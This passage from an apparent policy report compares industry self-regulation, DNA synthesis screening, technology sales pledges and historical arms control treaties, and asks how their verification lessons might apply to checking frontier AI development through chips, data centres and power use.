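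The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant, and this power backed up peer pressure from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). From late 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where some employees slept on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, resisted through several inspections, letters and meetings. INPO's concerns prompted the regulator to order a shutdown. A panel of industry figures convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan to restart, and several top executives lost their jobs. After failing on its own for more than two years, peer pressure worked once the plant needed the regulator's consent to reopen.

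INPO kept its inspection reports within the industry by design. At first it sent them to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers, but inspectors softened their wording because chief executives feared the consequences of blunt criticism. Taylor and Wolak (2012), citing Rees in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain that INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, which allowed franker criticism. The public can't read the reports, so it has to trust that the inspectors are strict. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and has questioned its dependence on the industry's money. POGO, a watchdog group, took the title of *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* from a 1987 complaint by an official at the regulator that the agency was giving way to industry pressure.

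American nuclear plants became more reliable. In the early 1970s they produced less than half the electricity they would have produced running at full power all year. By 2010 they produced about 91 percent, and emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. But the regulator also changed its methods after Three Mile Island, a few experienced companies bought many of the plants, and some states began paying owners more for reliable output. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore less direct than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up pollution cuts.

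### Why other industries don't copy it

Nuclear companies had the unusual advantage of barely competing with one another. Regulators set their prices to cover reasonable costs, so an owner that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to one that spent less. Taylor and Wolak warn that this protection is weakening as more plants sell into open electricity markets. Based on their figures, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $40,000 an hour above its running costs at ordinary prices. At the $3,000 per megawatt-hour that Texas reached in the summer of 2011, it would earn nearly $3 million an hour. An owner with a valve that may be faulty then has a large incentive to delay shutting down for repairs until the price falls.

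The public must also be able to do without the industry, or at least without more of it. Electricity can come from other fuels, so one more accident could have led politicians to close every reactor. People could also do without air travel in the 1950s, when only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, and this gave Boeing a reason to work closely with regulators on safety. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five by 1991, even though airlines flew at least ten times as much. Taylor and Wolak argue that governments consider banking essential, so a reckless bank doesn't expose its rivals to the same threat of closure.

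After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion killed 11 workers, the national commission proposed an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. It acknowledged obstacles, including that oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear operators and work in changing locations. The companies also feared that inspectors borrowed from competitors would learn their secrets, and they wanted assurance that cooperation would not expose them to antitrust claims. The commission insisted that the new body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, which had spent years resisting stricter safety rules. In 2011 the industry founded its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

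Frontier AI developers resemble the oil companies more than the nuclear operators on most of these points. They compete for customers, guard their methods and change their technology constantly. But as with nuclear power, a disaster at one company might turn the public against all of them.

### Checking orders for DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (Engineering Biology Research Consortium, 2022) recounts how a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA in 2006 and had it delivered to a London flat. In 2009, five leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and promised to check the sequences and the customer in every order. *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009) lists the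 five as Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* puts the founders' combined share of world capacity at about 80 percent. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, and it has continued to give its share as about 80 percent, for example in a notice on SynBioBeta, an industry website. If both figures are right, capacity outside the consortium has grown about as fast as capacity inside it. To join, a company has to demonstrate that it can screen, but the consortium doesn't require it to pass another test afterwards.

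Members pay for software and for experts to examine suspicious orders. Screening brings their honest customers only possible questions and delays, and those customers can buy from a supplier that doesn't ask. The American government has acknowledged that responsible suppliers have had to compete with companies that skip safeguards, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). No member can remove this disadvantage by itself, and the consortium can't impose costs on companies that never joined.

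Major American suppliers have therefore asked for a law that would bind the whole domestic market, much as DuPont wanted a treaty that would bind its European competitors. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that uniform standards would also help prevent regulatory capture, in which established companies bend the rules to their own advantage. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) counts the industry's support among the reasons for political progress but still lists capture as a risk.

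Screening remained voluntary for most suppliers in 2026, but an American policy of 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. A federal standards agency will test the suppliers and their screening tools instead of accepting their word. A violator can lose its funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

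Like the NIH's rules for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, this policy applies only to federally funded work. A House bill and a Senate bill would extend legal duties to suppliers regardless of who funds their customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are developing their own measures. Hopkins expects that American rules could also spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to American customers.

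The remaining gap in screening is probably among smaller suppliers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. By 2030 it wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen orders and customers, a target based on the number of companies rather than their capacity. It also wants 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, which would measure how well suppliers screen and not just whether they have promised to.

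### Facial recognition and armed robots

Some companies promise to limit who may use a product rather than how they make it. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large American technology companies stopped selling facial recognition to police, all within four days. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software at all. Amazon said it would bar police from using its system for one year. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until Congress passed a law governing the technology.

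Amazon, Microsoft and IBM each made these decisions unilaterally. Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in 2021, and Microsoft kept its ban while Congress failed to pass a law. IBM's promise proved narrower than it sounded. In 2023 the company won a British government contract to build a system that would match faces and fingerprints for police and immigration officials. IBM maintained that this was not general-purpose facial recognition.

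American police had little trouble finding other suppliers. The three large companies had given up a small part of their business, and this left more of the market to specialists such as Clearview AI, which depended on police customers and had no reason to join the halt. By 2023 Clearview said that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software.

In October 2022 six robot makers, led by Boston Dynamics, published a joint pledge not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible". The pledge included no inspections or penalties. It also had an obvious commercial purpose, because people who associate walking robots with guns may not want them in warehouses or homes. A year earlier Ghost Robotics, an American competitor that did not sign, had shown a robot dog carrying a rifle at an army trade fair.

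One of the six signatories was Unitree, a Chinese company that sells large numbers of inexpensive robot dogs. In May 2024, Chinese soldiers at a military exercise in Cambodia displayed rifle-carrying robots that closely resembled Unitree's. The company said it did not sell to the military. That could be true even if the robots were Unitree's, since a buyer can resell a robot or attach a weapon without telling the manufacturer. A company can therefore keep such a promise without preventing its robots from being armed.

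## Why did some arms limits between rival states last while others collapsed?

Governments that want to limit one another's weapons have to agree among themselves, because a promise by robot makers does not stop an army from buying robots elsewhere. Attempts at such agreements since the First World War have had very different results.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
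| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Size and total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Number of smaller warships | Ended in 1936, after Japan gave notice |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All atomic work with military uses | Peaceful research and power plants | Never agreed |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | All nuclear tests | Building weapons and preparing tests | Soviet Union resumed after 34 months |
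| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Still in force |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Number of long-range missile launchers | Warheads per missile; bombers | The freeze held, but warheads multiplied |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Defences against shorter-range missiles | United States withdrew in 2002 |

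### The battleship treaty of 1922

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan, allies in the First World War, were competing to build battleships. Britain was deeply in debt, Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy, and Congress was tiring of the cost of the American programme. On 12 November Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but less heavily armoured battlecruisers. Many were still under construction.

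Five governments signed the resulting treaty in February 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these ceilings:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
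| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns and, with a few exceptions, banned starting any for ten years. Governments had to remove the guns, the ammunition and either the side armour or the engines from most ships on the scrap list within six months of the treaty taking effect. There were no inspectors, and governments only had to tell one another when they began a replacement ship and how big it would be. But a battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so nobody could easily add one to a fleet in secret.

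Japan's naval planners had calculated that they needed 70 percent of American strength to defeat a fleet arriving from across the Pacific. Hughes offered 60 percent and held to it, helped by codebreakers who were reading Japan's instructions to its delegates. In return for Japan's acceptance, the United States promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain promised the same for Hong Kong. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, also saw that the treaty would shrink an American fleet that threatened Japan, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Without a treaty, Japan would have had to race a much larger economy and would probably have ended up with less than 60 percent.

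The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty did not limit the number of warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches, so navies began building cruisers of exactly that size. This is substitution, in which rivals respond to a limit on one activity by putting more effort into another that the agreement leaves free. Japan had a dozen cruisers with 8-inch guns by 1932. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to cap cruisers because the United States wanted large ones for long Pacific voyages, while Britain wanted 70, many of them smaller, to protect its trade. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps text) also extended the halt on new battleships to the end of 1936 for those three countries, France and Italy, with an exception for the last two.

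Japan then found another way around the limits by building large cruisers with the 6-inch guns that the London treaty allowed, on mountings designed to take 8-inch guns later. It fitted the bigger guns once the treaties had lapsed. Japan and Italy also cheated by building cruisers a tenth or more over the 10,000-ton limit, an excess that a foreign observer on the dockside could not easily see.

Katō Tomosaburō died a week after the Washington treaty took effect in August 1923. Katō Kanji, a naval adviser on the same delegation who had opposed the treaty's ratio, became a leader of the officers who wanted to abandon it. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overruled the naval staff to sign the London treaty, and that November a nationalist shot and fatally wounded him. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and the navy later forced many of the treaties' supporters into retirement. In December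 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and its withdrawal ended the treaty for every member.

Some historians blame the unequal ratio, because it gave Japanese nationalists a simple grievance. Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, gives more weight to the navy's internal struggle. The timing supports his view, since the ratio was no worse for Japan in 1934 than in 1922, and the London treaty had improved it for smaller ships. But by 1934 Japan had new leaders, who wanted an empire in China. The treaties don't fully explain American restraint, because for much of the period Congress paid for fewer ships than they allowed.

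### Inspection first or disarmament first?

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so there was no balance of forces for an agreement to preserve. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the attempt to put the technology under United Nations control before other countries acquired it. In March, a State Department group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had concluded that inspection alone would not work. It proposed a UN authority that would own all uranium and run every plant with military uses. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement broke down, no country would be far ahead in the race that followed.

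President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. Baruch kept much of an earlier proposal but left mining and refining to private companies. The earlier proposal had omitted enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a government history. Baruch insisted on guaranteed punishment for violations, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. On 14 June 1946, he told the delegates that they were choosing "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that reversed the order of the steps.

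| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of resources, including Soviet uranium | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end, once controls are working | Within three months |
| Who is in charge | A new authority that owns or licenses atomic plants | Two committees under the Security Council |
| Punishment | Swift, with no veto | Under each country's own laws; the veto stays |

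The order of steps in each plan, American and Soviet, left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs and could call off the rest of the plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could confirm that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own.

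Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which Wallace and others thought irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, regardless of any UN vote. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise. When the UN commission voted in December, ten members supported the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood that the plan had failed.

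Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes would each have been enough to prevent agreement. In August 1945 Stalin committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the project. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe. They also felt little urgency because they expected their monopoly, which ended in August 1949, to last for many years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

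There is less evidence for the Soviet side of this account. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from Stalin's files, but most concern the last three months of 1946, when both positions had already hardened. They can't show whether an earlier approach would have gone better. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed one in 1944, when he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, but neither leader agreed.

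Inspection also posed a problem that better diplomacy would not have removed. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspection open enough to reassure one side often exposes the other to attack. Counting battleships in a harbour in 1922 did little to help anyone sink them, but inspectors searching the Soviet Union for atomic plants in 1946 would have identified targets for the United States, the only country with atomic bombs.

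### A test halt without a treaty

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists later found that milk contained radioactive strontium from nuclear tests, and public pressure for a halt grew. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each government announced its own halt without signing an agreement.

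Setting the date of a nuclear testing halt in advance caused a rush to test before it. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, more than twice as many as the year before, and the last was the day before it stopped. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, after talks had opened, and then stopped too. American scientists then secretly conducted a few dozen experiments with nuclear explosions weaker than a pound of TNT, which their government did not count as tests.

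The commitment weakened as the talks dragged on. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to announce any test beforehand. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which was outside the arrangement, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev privately told Soviet weapons scientists that they would resume testing in the autumn. The Soviet government announced this at the end of August and resumed testing on 1 September. At least 45 tests followed in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

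The Soviet Union made no attempt to hide the explosions, so faster detection would not have helped. The Americans tested underground within two weeks, but they were not ready to test in the atmosphere and did not resume doing so until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviets. The US Air Force had disbanded its atmospheric testing unit on 16 August 1961, two weeks before the Soviet announcement. The head start a party gains by breaking a halt therefore depends on how quickly its rival can restart, as well as how quickly the rival detects the breach. This gives each party a reason to keep its teams and equipment ready during a halt, even though its rival may take this as a sign that it is preparing to break the halt.

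### Why a partial ban was easier

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests could continue as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

Atmospheric tests scatter radioactive material that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. An underground test mainly produces a tremor, and seismologists of the time could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. A tester could also weaken the tremor by setting off the explosion in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, while the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies,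 offered two or three. The treaty left out underground tests, so the two countries could agree to it without settling this dispute.

Small nuclear tests are still difficult to detect. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of them (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the blast imitated a decoupled explosion, a method China has been accused of using in secret.

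The partial ban also restricted the weapons laboratories much less. They could keep designing warheads and testing them underground, and American military chiefs made a strong underground programme one of their conditions for supporting the treaty. The chiefs also wanted to be able to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and the government set up a programme for this in 1963 because it had been unprepared to do so in 1961. The treaty also dealt with fallout, the main subject of public protest.

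The 1963 test ban treaty worked well as a health measure but did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more tests after 1963 than before. They gave up atmospheric tests partly because they had lost interest in them, having tested heavily in the previous two years and become able to meet most of their needs underground. France and China still had basic development to do and refused to sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The balloon ban had divided states in a similar way, since those with the most to gain from the new weapon stayed out.

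A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996, but it is not in force because it still lacks required ratifications from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

### Counting launchers in 1972

When the United States and the Soviet Union reached their first agreements to limit nuclear arsenals, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* offered the plan's failure in 1946 as a lesson for the next round of talks. By 1972 the two countries were in a very different position. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 launchers for long-range land-based missiles, compared with 1,054 American ones, while the United States led in warheads and bombers. Each could destroy the other even after being attacked first, and would keep that ability under a freeze.

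President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, following the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, later known as SALT I. One of them, the interim agreement, froze the number of missile launchers on land and at sea for five years. Both countries could check this with satellites, because missile silos are large enough to see from above and submarines were built in known shipyards.

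But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The United States had begun fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The agreement didn't limit them. By the late 1970s, while complying with the freeze, the United States had three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, for a total of roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers.

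The negotiators had discussed banning MIRVs in 1970. The United States proposed a ban on testing and deployment with inspectors to enforce it, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that would still have let it test, and so catch up. The Americans were ahead and saw no need to compromise. Within about five years the Soviet Union was deploying MIRVs on larger missiles, which threatened to destroy American missiles in their silos. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later regretted not having thought through what a world with MIRVs would be like.

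The SALT I freeze stopped the Soviet Union from adding silos, which it had been doing by the hundred every year in the late 1960s. With more silos, it could have deployed even more warheads. Critics conclude that SALT I merely redirected the race, which is largely true of the warheads. A second agreement, in 1979, capped the number of missiles with MIRVs. The US Senate never ratified it because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, but both governments said for several years that they would not undercut it.

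### The missile defence treaty

The other agreement of 1972 was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which let each country defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece. A 1974 amendment cut this to one site. Limiting defences was meant to help limit offensive weapons too, on the reasoning that a country would build more missiles if its rival could shoot them down. An attacker could usually add a warhead for less than the defender had to spend to stop it.

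Missile defence was easy for the United States to give up. Its system could not have stopped a full Soviet attack, and the Senate had come within one vote of blocking it in 1969. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States to keep its only completed site, in North Dakota, but Congress moved to close it almost as soon as it became fully operational in October 1975. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States had also renounced biological weapons, which it thought had little military use, before it signed the 1972 convention against them.

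The ABM Treaty survived one serious violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar in Siberia, at a location the treaty did not permit. The Soviet Union denied for years that this was a breach, then admitted it in 1989 and tore the radar down.

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty legally, with President George W. Bush giving the required six months' notice in December 2001 and the treaty ending in June 2002. Bush wanted to defend against a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea, which looked more feasible than stopping thousands from the Soviet Union. Russia was also too weak at the time to threaten an expensive arms race in reply. It called the decision a mistake, and the day after the treaty ended it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. In 2018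 President Putin presented new Russian weapons designed to evade missile defences and described them as a response to the American withdrawal.

### How states left

None of these arrangements ended because of cheating. Each ended after one party announced that it was leaving: Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty after giving notice in 1934, the Soviet Union left the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961, and the United States gave notice in 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Cheating also rarely ended the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed. Other parties to the arms limits tolerated cruisers that exceeded the weight limit and argued for six years about a prohibited Soviet radar, because neither violation was large enough to change who would win a war.

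The notice period mattered more in these cases. Japan's two years' notice gave its rivals time to prepare. After the treaty expired, the United States and Japan began their first new battleships within days of each other in the autumn of 1937. Japan's was the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, at over 60,000 tons. American intelligence badly underestimated it, so Japan gained some surprise from the design but no head start. The Soviet Union gave about two days' notice in 1961 and gained a lead of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing.

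Rough parity helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to limits in 1972, but parity isn't essential, since Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage in 1922. A government only has to prefer the balance an agreement would preserve to the one it expects without an agreement. Japan's leaders had that preference in 1922, but their successors no longer did by 1934. Stalin expected in 1946 to have a bomb before long, so he had little reason to accept the Baruch Plan, which would have left the Americans with the only bombs until its final stage. New leaders endanger an agreement partly because they may make this comparison differently even when the weapons have not changed.

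The limits that were easiest to check also did the most to encourage rivals to shift to weapons the limits didn't cover. Governments limited hulls and silos, which were easy to count, and then competed over guns and warheads, which were harder to see. Counts are therefore an unreliable measure of success, because governments can follow an agreement exactly while the danger it was meant to limit keeps growing.

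### Nuclear limits in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits while the two countries worked out a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which have since passed.

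The American government wants any new agreement to include China, which was never a party to the treaties between Washington and Moscow and is enlarging its arsenal. Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the administration was pressing China in October to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, points out that these countries, Britain and France have held a formal dialogue of this kind since 2010 without tangible results. It wants all five to freeze the size of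 their nuclear forces while they negotiate.

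## How can each side check that the others have stopped?

Inspection is the simplest way to verify an agreement, but states have usually refused it, even when limiting arms would have saved both sides a lot of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute these refusals to the same problem that inspection posed for the Baruch Plan, under which a search for hidden Soviet atomic plants would also have shown the United States what to bomb.

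### Seeing enough without seeing too much

The argument concerns two states, A and B, where B might secretly arm and A wants to know whether it has. Fear of cheating can't by itself explain why they fail to agree, because B could open its territory and prove its innocence. If inspectors could see everything about B's arming and learn nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A would detect any cheating immediately, so B would gain no more from cheating than from racing openly, and both would save the cost of the race by keeping the deal.

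But inspectors also learn other things, such as where B keeps its weapons and how well they work. A deal therefore has to let A see enough to catch cheating early, but not so much that A would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than comply. Sometimes no level of inspection does both, and the deal fails even though both states would prefer it to a race.

This example puts invented numbers into Coe and Vaynman's formulas. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100. Without a deal they race or fight, which wastes 10 and leaves A with 50 and B with 40. With a deal they get 50 each. In each period B can secretly spend 1 on a 10 percent chance of developing a new weapon, which would raise its share to 70. If A catches a failed attempt, the deal ends and B drops to 40. With a discount factor of 0.99, B keeps the deal as long as A would catch at least 11 percent of failed attempts.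 If B could arm three times as fast, with a 30 percent chance per period, A would have to catch at least 71 percent.

Faster arming also reduces how much A can safely learn. B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth about 42 to B at the slower speed and 48 at the faster one. Any deal has to give B at least that much, so A can get at most about 58 at the slower speed and 52 at the faster one. If the inspectors' findings make an attack worth more than that to A, no deal will satisfy both states.

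### Palaces and empty cupboards

In Iraq, Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have helped the people it was supporting in plots to overthrow Saddam Hussein. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched the country for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that it was hiding something. The sites it blocked were mostly Saddam's palaces and the offices of a security service that had both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. The CIA had reportedly placed its own people in inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

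Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the great powers managed to limit battleships but not aircraft because spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship, and the missile freeze of 1972 became possible only with spy satellites.

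The arms races studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending a better method of inspection would have prevented.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks the theory should first explain why adversaries would negotiate at all. Two hostile superpowers agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles, so Trachtenberg (2025) goes too far when he argues, in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, that states with opposed aims can't reach meaningful agreements. A more damaging objection is that states may not punish the cheating they detect, as A always does in the model. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violators because it wants to protect the agreement. The United States did argue for six years about a forbidden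 Soviet radar, but the members of the Montreal Protocol imposed no penalty for the illegal CFC-11.

### Germs, chemicals and missiles

Three arms treaties handled inspection in very different ways.

| | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | INF Treaty, 1987 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it banned | Developing, making and keeping biological weapons | American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Developing, making, keeping and using chemical weapons |
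| Inspection | None | Visits to listed sites, and a permanent post at one factory in each country, until 2001 | Declarations, then visits to weapons sites and chemical plants |
| Worst known violation | A huge Soviet weapons programme | A Russian cruise missile, according to the United States | Syria's use of chemical weapons after joining |
| Status in 2026 | In force, still without inspectors | Ended in 2019 | In force |

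Under the biological convention, a government that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Before the ban took effect in 1975, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network that made drugs and vaccines and secretly developed weapons from germs such as plague and smallpox. It grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe them. Firm evidence about Biopreparat reached the West only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted to the weapons programme in 1992.

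Inspectors might not have found it quickly either, because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Coe and Vaynman point out that most of Iraq's biological programme also came to light through a defector, even though UN inspectors were already in the country. Governments still spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

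Chemical companies had similar worries, since the layout of a plant can show a competitor how its products are made. Negotiators of the chemical convention therefore worked out the inspections with the industry, and some American plants hosted practice visits. Companies that handle more than set amounts of certain chemicals report this to their governments, which pass the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Its inspectors then visit a selection of plants. Under a rule called managed access, a plant may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers if these are unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors can also analyse samples on the spot with software that shows results only for listed chemicals.

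The American chemical industry's trade association campaigned for the United States to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It had helped shape inspections that its members could accept, and it estimated that if the United States stayed out, the convention's trade restrictions could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, but Congress then passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

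By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons are harder to check for. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but attacked a town with sarin in 2017. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

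The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty needed inspectors because its missiles travelled on trucks that satellites could lose track of. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have studied American stealth technology and radar. By the second round of talks, the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The Americans now asked for much less, including access to a single missile factory, where a sensor at the gate would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

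By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice. The Trump administration also wanted to be free to match China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles with the banned ranges. Alleged cheating played a larger part in ending this treaty than in ending the limits on battleships or missile defences. Inspectors at the old factory gate would probably not have prevented the alleged violation, since a different company made the cruise missile.

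### What outsiders could see of AI

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, because warships are large and distinctive. AI development resembles warships in some ways and cyber weapons in others. A training run on 100,000 advanced chips needs about 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. A building that uses that much power is hard to hide. The methods for training a better model can fit in a few pages of notes, which are much easier to hide.

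| What to check | How to check it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records of the few companies that can make the most advanced ones; counts on site | What the chips are computing |
| Data centres | Satellite images, building permits, visits | Whose work they are running |
| Power use | Utility records and meters | Whether the power goes to customers, research or training |
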